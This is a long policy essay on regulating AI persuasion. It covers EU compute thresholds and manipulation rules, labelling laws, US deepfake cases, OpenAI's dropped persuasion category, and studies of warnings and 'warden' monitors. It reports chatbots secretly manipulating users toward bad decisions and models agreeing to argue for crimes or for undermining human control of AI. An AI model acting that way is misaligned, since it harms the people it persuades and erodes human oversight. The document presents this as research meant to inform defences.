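Training computation is a poor guide to persuasive ability. Llama 3.1 8B, which matched the August 2024 GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies, is on the other side of the threshold from it:

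Llama 3.1 8B: 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-thirteenth of the threshold
GPT-4o: about 50 × 7.5 × 10²³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold

Counting any extra training for persuasion would hardly change this. Suppose a campaign trains the Llama model further on 50,000 persuasive conversations of 2,000 tokens each, or 10⁸ tokens in all. By the usual estimate,

Extra training = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

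The campaign's training adds less than a thousandth of one percent to the model's total. The campaign would have to repeat it nearly two million times to reach 10²⁵. Having the model write 12 drafts and send the best one doesn't count, because it happens after training.

The campaign would probably not count as the model's developer either. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, that threshold is 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50,000 times what the campaign used.

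The threshold is only a presumption, which makes this problem less serious. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size of the training data. The developer of a larger model can try to show that it isn't dangerous, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. But the Commission can't designate a small model it doesn't know about, and a campaign that runs a modified Llama on its own computers has no reason to tell the Commission.

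The European Commission can also change the threshold, which its *Recital 111* describes as "initial" and likely to change with algorithms and hardware. It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. When negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023, outside estimates put only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini Ultra above it. Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. Raising the threshold would keep the duties focused on the largest models, while lowering it would cover more of the small models that better methods have made capable. The Commission can't do both with a single number, and a threshold low enough to cover the Llama model would also include a great many harmless ones.

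The threshold is still useful because it is easy to check, developers can estimate their computation before training begins, and large models tend to be more capable in general. But it was never meant to measure persuasion, and a model trained with little computation may still be persuasive.

### What counts as harmful manipulation

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 doesn't depend on computation, so it applies to small models too. In 2021 the Commission proposed to ban only "subliminal techniques" that cause physical or psychological harm. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, gave the example of a toy that talks a child into doing something dangerous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021). A chatbot that argues in plain text isn't subliminal, so the proposal would have missed most of the persuasion that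 researchers have since measured.

The final version is broader. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and that the ban now also applies when the distortion of people's behaviour is only an effect of the system and not its purpose. The Commission's guidelines set these conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
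2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the behaviour and the harm.

A chatbot that persuaded an elderly man to hand over his savings by lying to him would meet these conditions. The political chatbots in the persuasion experiments probably wouldn't. The guidelines treat an emotional appeal as lawful if the system is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information. They also don't count a model's accidental falsehoods as a banned practice if the provider has warned users about them. Some of the most persuasive chatbots made many inaccurate claims, so a regulator could ask whether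 that was deception, but it would also have to identify a significant harm. The guidelines discuss financial, physical and psychological harm, and someone who changes their mind about nuclear power hasn't obviously suffered any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them.

This apparent gap may be deliberate, since a ban on changing many people's minds would cover every successful election campaign. A chatbot that uses misleading claims to nudge millions of people slightly is a harder case, because no single person is harmed enough to meet the fourth condition. The guidelines include scale and cumulative effects as factors, but regulators and courts would have to decide whether those are enough.

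Older laws already cover some of what the ban leaves out. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices only requires that a practice be likely to distort an average consumer's decision to buy, even if it causes no significant harm. It could well apply to a bookshop chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored titles. The AI Act's drafters expected older laws to cover such cases, as the Future of Life Institute (2022) noted when the Act was still a proposal. No equally broad law prohibits misleading voters.

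### Marking and labelling in Europe and China

Article 50 of the AI Act is about telling people when they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, there are three main duties that affect persuasion:

- The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know from the start that they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious.
- The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark its output so that software can detect it.
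- Anyone who uses AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Open-source systems aren't exempt (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026), though the marking duty will be hard to enforce against someone who removes the mark at home. On 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duties began, the European Commission published a voluntary code with practical instructions for marking and labelling (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

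The exemptions are large. A man who makes a deepfake of a minister for fun and posts it online doesn't have to label it, because he is acting in a personal capacity. A political party can publish an AI-written article without a label if a knowledgeable person has checked its substance and someone takes legal responsibility for it. This is sensible for newspapers, where an editor's check matters more than who wrote the first draft, but it also means a campaign's most carefully prepared AI propaganda is the least likely to carry a label.

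China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, go further by requiring ordinary users to declare AI-generated content when they post it and platforms to look for it. A platform must check each file's hidden data for a record that AI made it. If there is no record but the platform's software finds other traces of AI, the platform must tell viewers that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. These rules cover the man with the deepfake, but they rely on detectors, and wrongly labelling a real protest video "suspected AI" would help any official who wanted people to doubt it.

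China issued rules that covered chatbots five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its regulation of "deep synthesis", dated 25 November 2022, applied to text and conversation as well as images and voices. The EU's 2021 proposal did not cover AI-generated text. Its drafters might have avoided at least that gap by listing more types of content, even if they couldn't have foreseen what chatbots would become.

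### Whether labels make AI less persuasive

AI labels tell people something they may want to know, but they don't seem to make a message much less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on people's opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

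Other experiments have found that people rate AI less favorably than humans. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human. In another, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These results may be compatible because people say they would rather hear from a human when asked about the author, but then respond to the argument itself.

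Most later tests had similar results. Esther Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment made no significant difference either.

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake confessions after warning some of them that the video was fake. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including people who believed the warning. A label might still help people judge a deepfake more than it helps them judge an argument, since a fake confession is worthless as evidence, whereas an argument about tuition fees is equally good whoever wrote it.

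All of these tests were short. Labels might have more effect over several years if people gradually learned that AI-labelled content was often misleading, as they learned to ignore banners. They might also have less effect, because once nearly everything on a screen carries the same label, people can't use it to tell content apart.

### American election deepfake laws and an old robocall law

By the end of 2025, more than half of American states had laws against deceptive deepfakes in elections. Many of these laws ban or restrict the deepfakes for a fixed period before the vote, and they often exempt content that carries a disclosure.

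A federal court struck down two California laws against deceptive election content. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said that such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed a law against materially deceptive election content. It required parodies to carry a disclaimer in type so large that, according to Kohls, it would have filled his screen. Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 Mendez struck it down for violating the First Amendment. That month he also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove deceptive content, because a 1996 federal statute protects platforms from liability for what users post.

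Minnesota's law survived an early challenge by Kohls and a state legislator, but for reasons that had little to do with its merits. The judge found that Kohls lacked standing because the law didn't cover his parodies, and that the legislator had waited too long to sue.

California's laws failed because American courts protect a great deal of false political speech, and the courts would have had the same objection if AI had been changing more slowly. The state acted quickly, passing its main law within two months of the Harris video.

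The response to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire was even quicker and has lasted better. The calls went out on 21 January 2024. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Congress wrote that wording with recorded sales pitches in mind, decades before anyone could clone a voice for $5. Under the ruling, callers generally need people's consent before using an AI-generated voice in an automated call.

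The ruling covers only telephone calls, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that sends messages through an app. The FCC fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million under an older rule against disguising the number a call comes from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act, so a judge could still disagree about what "artificial" means.

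### The objection that old laws are enough

The robocall ruling supports those who think the pacing problem is exaggerated. In an earlier essay, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses points out that most new technology doesn't require the law to change. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses his hands or a newly invented device. Likewise, a fraudster who clones a voice commits fraud, and a campaign that publishes a fake video of its opponent taking bribes may be liable for defamation.

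*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the future needs protection from the law. It says each breakthrough since the printing press has led to wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and discourage experiments. It argues that the general principles judges have built up over centuries would work better. English printing gives this account some support, since the printers' guild benefited from its power to seize unlicensed books. California's treatment of parody is a more recent example of a hurried rule doing harm.

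The robocall case supports this argument less than it first appears to, because the 1991 Act was itself written for a particular technology, automated calls. A regulator applied that statute to cloned voices, rather than judges stretching an old principle to cover them. It could do so because Congress had used the broad word "artificial" to describe the voices the Act covers.

General law also depends on someone being harmed enough to sue. A man who loses his savings to a cloned-voice scam has a clear case. If an assistant uses selective facts to shift a million voters by one point each, no voter has lost much, most will never know, and no traditional legal claim fits what happened. Courts will probably handle AI fraud against individuals well enough. They have much less law to apply when the harm is small for each person but large in total, which is the kind of harm that more persuasive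 AI is most likely to do to politics.

### Ways to make rules last longer

The usual advice is to write technology-neutral rules, which describe what people do or experience rather than how a machine works. The 1991 Act contains both kinds of wording, which allows a comparison. "Artificial" voice describes what the listener hears, and it still fitted after 33 years. The same Act defines an automatic dialler as equipment that uses "a random or sequential number generator". In 2021 the Supreme Court read this definition literally and decided that it didn't cover Facebook's system, which sent texts to stored numbers. Many modern diallers also work from lists, so companies can annoy just as many people without using an automatic dialler as the Act defines it.

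Neutral wording like "significant harm" will still make sense in 2040, but it may take years of decisions before anyone knows what it covers. A figure like 10²⁵ is clear from the first day but becomes less suitable with every generation of AI. The Omnibus's new bans on sexual images are an attempt to combine the two approaches. A provider that didn't design its system to make such images can avoid the ban by having "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and adequate safeguards have to keep up with the state of the art. A filter that was good enough in 2026 may therefore not be good enough in 2028, even if the law hasn't been amended.

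Delegated powers let an official body update details without a new law, as the Commission can do with the 10²⁵ threshold. Its power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. They also have three months, extendable to six, to reject each change. That period alone is about as long as some models stay current, though much shorter than the 39 months the Act itself took. Delegated powers also only cover details that lawmakers thought to delegate. The Commission can't add a new banned practice to Article 5, so the bans on sexual images had to go through Parliament.

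The Commission must also consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. Review clauses like this take little effort and ensure that someone considers the question, but they may only produce a report that nobody acts on. A better review would test each new generation of models in the same way, so that lawmakers could see whether the problem had grown since the previous generation.

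A sunset clause is stricter, because the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. California's first law against election deepfakes, passed in 2019, was due to expire at the start of 2023. In 2022 the legislature extended it to 2027, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers revisited the rule as the clause intended, but slightly too early to learn from the technology that was about to change the problem. Tying the expiry to an event, such as the first time cheap tools can clone a voice, might have worked better than setting a fixed date, provided somebody was responsible for noticing when the event happened.

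## Rules triggered by measured persuasive ability

A rule that takes effect when AI reaches a certain ability, rather than on a fixed date, needs someone to measure the ability. The usual proposal is to test every model and let the result decide which duties apply. Such a rule names no technology and no amount of computation, so in principle it would cover a small model that persuades very well and ignore a large one that doesn't. It works in five steps:

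1. Someone names a risk, such as political manipulation on a large scale.
2. They choose a test of the ability that would make it possible.
3. They set a threshold, above which a model is too dangerous to release unprotected.
4. They decide which safeguards a model above the threshold needs.
5. They test again when the model changes or a new one replaces it.

So far AI developers have written most of these rules for themselves. OpenAI's rules on persuasion are the most instructive because the company set thresholds, published test results for several models, and then dropped the category.

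### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated persuasion as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk, along with cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models that act autonomously. It graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match, because a model can produce anything up to that level at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's content can match or do |
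|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI planned to rate each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards, and develop it further only if it rated High or lower with them. It would also test models during training, including whenever "effective compute" (roughly, computation adjusted for better training methods) more than doubled.

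The framework describes an imaginary case in which a newly trained model scores High for persuasion, so OpenAI holds back its release and protects it from theft by groups such as foreign propagandists. Staff propose safeguards, which might mean training the model to refuse some requests or offering it only to trusted users. Once management approves the safeguards, staff keep testing the model with and without them. It still scores High without them but Medium with them. An outside auditor confirms the results, and OpenAI releases the model.

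The Critical level is close to superhuman persuasion in the strong sense. The High level is harder to apply because it compares a model to a "country-wide change agent". Father Coughlin would surely count as one, but he had a huge radio audience, and no test of a model's writing can show whether it would reach an audience like that.

### The Reddit test

OpenAI's main published test with human judges used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and reward any reply that changes it. According to the September 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, the company collected posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Other people rated each reply from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 ratings in all. The test did not consider whether the original poster would have been convinced. A model's percentile was the chance that a random reply from it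 would get a higher rating than a random human reply.

GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, GPT-4o 78.1 and the new o1-preview 81.8. OpenAI would have counted a score above 95 as clearly superhuman.

The test soon stopped distinguishing between models. In December 2024, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* put both the finished o1 and an updated GPT-4o between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep Research System Card* gave the same range in early 2025. OpenAI rated all three new models Medium.

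OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published two days after the one for Deep Research, left out the Reddit test. It reported only two persuasion tests, both games in which a model tries to get GPT-4o to hand over money or say a secret word. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of the money games, more than any other model, partly by asking for just two or three dollars. Deep Research took more money in total but did worse than GPT-4o at the word game. These games measure how well a model persuades another model, and the models rank differently in each game.

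In both February documents, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because the real risk also depends on how people personalise, distribute and repeat content. The influence operations OpenAI had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. The 2023 framework sketched a test of this, in which people would talk to a digital "friend" over a long period, but none of these five system cards includes such a test.

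### Why OpenAI dropped the category

In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion. The new version tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible way for it to happen.
- Tests can measure the capability behind it.
- It would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
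- It would be new, and not something people could already do with older tools.
- It would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. The severity condition can't be the whole explanation, since the 2023 framework defined catastrophic risk in much the same way and still included persuasion. The last condition is a more likely reason, because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. But a country can't easily rerun an election after finding out that manipulation decided it.

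OpenAI now relies instead on banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, instructing its models not to manipulate political views, and investigating misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and points to its support for provenance standards and laws. This argument is a good one because a model's influence depends heavily on distribution, which a test before release can't measure. But provenance is a weak substitute because it helps more against faked photographs than against persuasive arguments.

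The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts much less of this reasoning. He objects that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a "research category", its label for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but need more study. The objection is strong because OpenAI had said only weeks earlier that it needed better ways to assess persuasion. Keeping persuasion in that category would have committed the company to developing better assessments without delaying any release.

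### Google DeepMind and the EU's code

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its safety framework covers. Roughly, a model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This avoids comparing AI with people, but someone still has to decide what "substantially" means.

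The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers who sign it must assess. OpenAI signed, so it must still assess this risk in Europe even though its own framework no longer covers it. But the code is voluntary and lets developers define their own risk levels. It also uses the AI Act's computation threshold, which a small but persuasive model can fall below.

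### Models that agree to persuade

A persuasive model does little harm if it refuses harmful requests, so its persuasive ability and its tendency to refuse need separate tests. In the December tests, the version of o1 with safeguards refused to write political messages, and OpenAI left it out of that comparison. The version without safeguards wrote them, and judges preferred its messages to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time. The safeguards therefore left o1's persuasive ability available to anyone who could get around them.

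*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, measures models' willingness to persuade. It repeats a test from August 2025 on newer models. The researchers tell a model to persuade a user, on topics ranging from the superiority of cake over pie to joining a terrorist group, and count how often it tries. Leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but many had been willing to persuade someone else to commit one. The results below are for topics that nearly everyone would consider harmful, including murder, torture and child abuse.

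| Model | Share of harmful requests it attempted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Almost all |
| Gemini 3 Pro, less insistent prompt | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |

In August even the most cautious model had tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models were a clear improvement, while Google's flagship got much worse. Results for successive Gemini releases went up and down over the year with no overall trend. A regulator can't assume a new model is as safe as the one it replaced, which is a good argument for testing every release.

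The contrast also shows that companies can prevent this behaviour if they try. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still refused only 15 to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

Kowal and colleagues can't ethically test whether the harmful arguments would persuade people. Google did measure belief change on other topics for its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones but saw no evidence that it was better at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, with margins of error too wide to rule out chance. They think the most likely explanation is that the model was more effective, which is a reasonable guess, but the data don't establish it.

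### Small trials and the burden of proof

The disagreement over Gemini shows a problem with any rule based on tests. Suppose an old model changes the minds of 10 people out of 50 and a new one changes 17 out of 50. The odds have roughly doubled, from 10:40 to 17:33, but a gap that large would appear about one time in nine even if the models were equally persuasive. If duties apply only when a result is statistically significant, a developer can avoid them by testing too few people.

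The burden of proof could instead fall on the developer, who would have to show that the plausible range of effects lies below the threshold. A small trial would then count against the model because it leaves a wide range. This would be harder on small companies because large trials are expensive, but a shared testing body could spread the cost.

### After AI passes the human benchmark

Comparisons with people become less informative once AI is ahead. If ratings of human and AI replies follow bell curves of equal width, then

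Percentile = Φ(gap ÷ √2),

where the gap is the difference between the average AI reply and the average human one, in standard deviations, and Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a percentage. The rise from GPT-3.5's 50th percentile to GPT-4o's 78th corresponds to a gain of 1.1 standard deviations. Going from the 95th to the 99th takes nearly as big a gain, about 1.0, but looks tiny on the percentile scale.

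If a rule requires the same safeguard for every model that beats expert persuaders, regulators don't need to measure how far a model exceeds them. If stronger models need stronger safeguards, regulators need a scale that continues past human performance, such as points of opinion change compared with the same older open model in every trial. They could also measure how much of the opinion change remains after a month, or whether people give up something they value as a result.

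### Prompts and later changes

A model can also fall above or below a threshold depending on the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 would have crossed a 15-point threshold with the plain prompt but not with the fact-based one. The obvious remedy is to try many prompts and judge the model by its most persuasive result. OpenAI's 2023 framework went further and required tests of versions specially trained for misuse.

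A one-time test can't anticipate every later improvement. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, predicts that better post-training will raise persuasiveness, perhaps more than larger models will. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower limit on what a model can do. Its 2025 framework covers minor updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a company may not discover such an increase unless it tests the update. A short test of every update, followed by a full trial if the short test shows a jump, would avoid this problem.

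### Trials that take longer than releases

Human trials are slower than software tests. Anthropic needed 3,832 participants for its 2024 comparison, which covered only short written arguments. OpenAI ran its human tests of o3-mini on a "near-final" version rather than the released one. That may have made little difference, but post-training in the last weeks before a release could change how persuasive a model is.

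OpenAI's 2025 framework handles frequent releases with automated tests for each one and deeper studies when needed. Automated persuasion tests would first have to predict effects on people, and the money and word games are poor evidence that they can. Regulators could also leave a safety margin. Suppose they consider an average effect of 20 points dangerous, a full trial takes as long as one model generation, and a generation can add 3.5 points, as happened between the two GPT-4o releases. They would require safeguards starting at 16.5 points, so that the next model couldn't pass 20 before the trial ended. The margin would fail if one generation made a much bigger jump, and it would impose safeguards on some models that never become dangerous.

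### Who can change the rule

A company that writes its own threshold can also remove it, as OpenAI did, and can weaken the safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework sets conditions for this, including announcing the change, keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's and determining that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, which OpenAI judges itself.

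Persuasion thresholds and tests must be open to some revision. The 2023 framework described its own thresholds as speculative, and a law that made the percentile score on Reddit's ChangeMyView the official measure would have kept a test in use after it stopped being useful, which took only months. A regulator could keep the category and the duty to test in law, and let an independent body replace tests that no longer work. OpenAI could then have retired the ChangeMyView test in February 2025, but would have had to replace it with another human test before releasing GPT-4.5.

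## Which historical lessons survive a moving target

People adapted to print and radio while both were improving, but the effect of a single message seems to have stayed roughly constant. History therefore doesn't show whether a society could adapt to messages that become more persuasive every year.

### A model of catching up

Let C be the number of points by which a conversation with AI would move someone in a society with no defences. Let A be the part of that effect that habits, institutions and laws cancel out. The difference between them is the adaptation gap, the distance between what a medium can do and what a society is prepared for. Suppose society closes the gap at a fixed yearly rate k:

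dA/dt = k(C − A)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The model is only an illustration, and it treats all AI persuasion as something to defend against, although some of it benefits people.

If k is 0.139 (ln 2 ÷ 5), society closes half of any gap in five years, provided the medium stays the same. The table shows the results for four kinds of medium.

| Capability C | Gap in the long run | Example with k = 0.139 |
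|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Vanishes | A gap of 8 points falls to 1 in 15 years |
| Rises by g points a year | Settles at g/k | With g = 1.1, about 8 points |
| Grows exponentially at rate r | Settles at the share r/(r + k) of C | If C doubles every five years, half of C |
| Follows an S-curve | Widens, then closes | If C rises by 1.1 points a year for 15 years and then stops, the gap is 7 points in year 15 and 3.5 in year 20 |

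If the medium adds a constant g points to the gap each year and society closes a fraction k of it, the gap stops widening when k × gap = g. Here g is 1.1 points a year, from the earlier forecast based on scale. A society that starts with no gap would have a gap of about 4 points after five years and 6 after ten. AI would keep getting more persuasive, but a conversation would never move people by much more than 8 points.

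The model partly supports the premise that societies adapted because their target was stable. If the medium keeps improving at a steady rate, the gap never closes. But its width depends on the medium's rate of improvement (g) relative to people's rate of adaptation (k), and doubling k helps as much as halving g. Someone who says that AI changes too fast for history to be useful needs an estimate of both rates.

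Exponential growth is the most worrying case because the gap in points grows without limit, but it can't last long on a 100-point opinion scale. An S-curve seems more likely if, for example, people's limited reading time caps how many claims a chatbot can make. The lessons of print would then eventually apply, and most of the harm would come in the middle years.

A fixed medium doesn't guarantee success either, because people forget what they learned, and young people have to learn it from the beginning. If society also loses defences at a rate f,

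dA/dt = k(C − A) − fA,

then even with a fixed medium the gap settles at f/(k + f) of C. If society forgets as fast as it learns, half of the medium's effect remains for ever.

### The unmeasured speed of adaptation

Nobody has measured k. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, looks for possible responses, carries one out, and measures whether it worked. In those terms, k depends on how long each cycle takes and how much of the gap it closes. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI. That would be useful, but a society's capacity to cope isn't the same as how fast it catches up.

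There may be no single k to measure. A society might adapt quickly in its habits and slowly in its laws, a difference the model leaves out. People learned to ignore banner advertisements within a few years, while England took more than two centuries to pass a copyright law for a press that had hardly changed.

Research on harm is one slow part of the cycle. The psychologist Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue in *Science* that the evidence comes too late to hold technology companies to account. Matias told the University of Cambridge that products change daily or weekly, and that a study can be out of date before researchers finish it. He and Orben propose public registers where people can report harm, and they want researchers to start testing remedies before they have proved its cause. Both proposals would raise k by shortening a round of the cycle, but the second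 would also produce some remedies for harms that didn't exist.

### Inoculation against misinformation

The best evidence on how long people keep a defence against misleading arguments comes from research on "inoculation". The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. People see a weakened example of a misleading argument and an explanation of what is wrong with it, which should help them resist the full argument later. A lesson can rebut one false claim or teach people to recognise a technique that many false claims share, such as appeals to fear.

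*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, that measured how quickly resistance to misinformation fades after a text lesson, a game or a video. The text lesson defended the scientific consensus on climate change, the game had people invent fake news, and the video explained how posts use emotional language to mislead. Some people got a booster after about nine days. The effects below are in standard deviations.

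| Lesson | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, could be chance | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Video | 0.30 | Not given here | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lesson lost nearly half its effect in eight days. At that rate its effect would have fallen to 0.07 after 29 days, but it was still 0.28, so most of the forgetting happened early. Because the three lessons used different tests, the table can't show which works best. The video result is less secure than it looks, because Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that video effects lost significance within two weeks without a booster.

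How well people remembered the lesson was the most consistent predictor of how well it protected them. The best video booster repeated how to spot manipulative language, and the effect a month later was 0.44. Another booster reminded people that misinformation was a threat but didn't repeat the explanation, and the effect was 0.26. People who read the text lesson twice did better than people who read it once, though that difference could be due to chance.

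Other studies of games and videos have found longer-lasting protection. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites earlier work in which the benefit of a 15-minute game had worn off after two months. When researchers kept testing the players, the benefit was still intact after three months, possibly because the tests worked as boosters.

The most durable result comes from van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. They showed young British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation and later asked them which technique a made-up headline used. Of those who had seen the video, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later the gap was still 22 points. Advertising the video cost only $8.25 per thousand views.

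This result probably overstates what the video achieved. The control group did worse than chance on a two-choice question, and the viewers did only a little better than chance. Instagram's tools didn't allow full randomisation, and people counted as viewers only if they watched at least half the video. Each group gave 403 answers, but the researchers asked about 188,000 people in the control group and only 45,000 viewers. The viewers were therefore about four times as likely to answer, which suggests they were more interested from the start. The people who answered five months later may also not have been the same ones who answered the first time.

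Researchers also disagree about whether inoculation improves people's judgement or only makes them suspicious, as some deepfake training does. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, reports that two earlier studies found it made people more suspicious but no better at telling true news from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos did improve this ability. But Stafford points out that inoculation researchers had run those experiments themselves. An independent team would have to repeat the result to settle the dispute.

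These experiments track what a person forgets after one lesson, so they don't measure k, which concerns how fast a whole society learns. They do suggest that forgetting belongs in the model. If a school taught pupils about AI persuasion only once, at 14, the lesson would probably be of little help to them by the time they could vote.

### Warnings and AI guards

A short warning can protect people from AI persuasion, at least for a few minutes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37 to 60%) and didn't detectably reduce their trust in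 AI generally.

The gain was modest in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after the conversation, so the protection might fade, as the effects of inoculation do. They also didn't test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If the warning made people discount everything the chatbot wrote, it would also make a chatbot less able to talk someone out of a false belief.

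The result is still surprising, because labeling messages as AI-written has had little effect, and messages targeted to personality kept their advantage even when people were warned about the targeting. The wording may explain the difference. Knowing that AI wrote an argument doesn't help readers decide whether to trust it, but learning that the writer may be leaving out the other side gives them a reason to look for what is missing. Telling people which view the chatbot would argue for added no detectable protection.

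AI could also help defenders keep up. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people made decisions with the help of a chatbot, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of the conversations, the chatbot secretly pushed them towards a particular choice, often a bad one. Some participants had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. The chatbot's manipulation succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it.

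The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it was watching, which suggests that defenders don't need the newest AI. They can also replace their warden whenever a better model comes out, which is much quicker than changing a school curriculum. If AI let a society close half of the gap in one year rather than five, k would be 0.69 and the lasting gap in the steady-growth example would shrink from 8 points to 1.6.

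Wardens also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when the chatbot was honest, partly because the warden flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as manipulation. In hiring, the warden's protection against the dishonest chatbot was small enough to be due to chance. The decisions were invented and had little at stake, and everyone in the warden group got a warden automatically. In ordinary life, people would have to install a warden and keep reading its warnings, and the company supplying it could use those warnings to push its own views.

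### Learning the tricks

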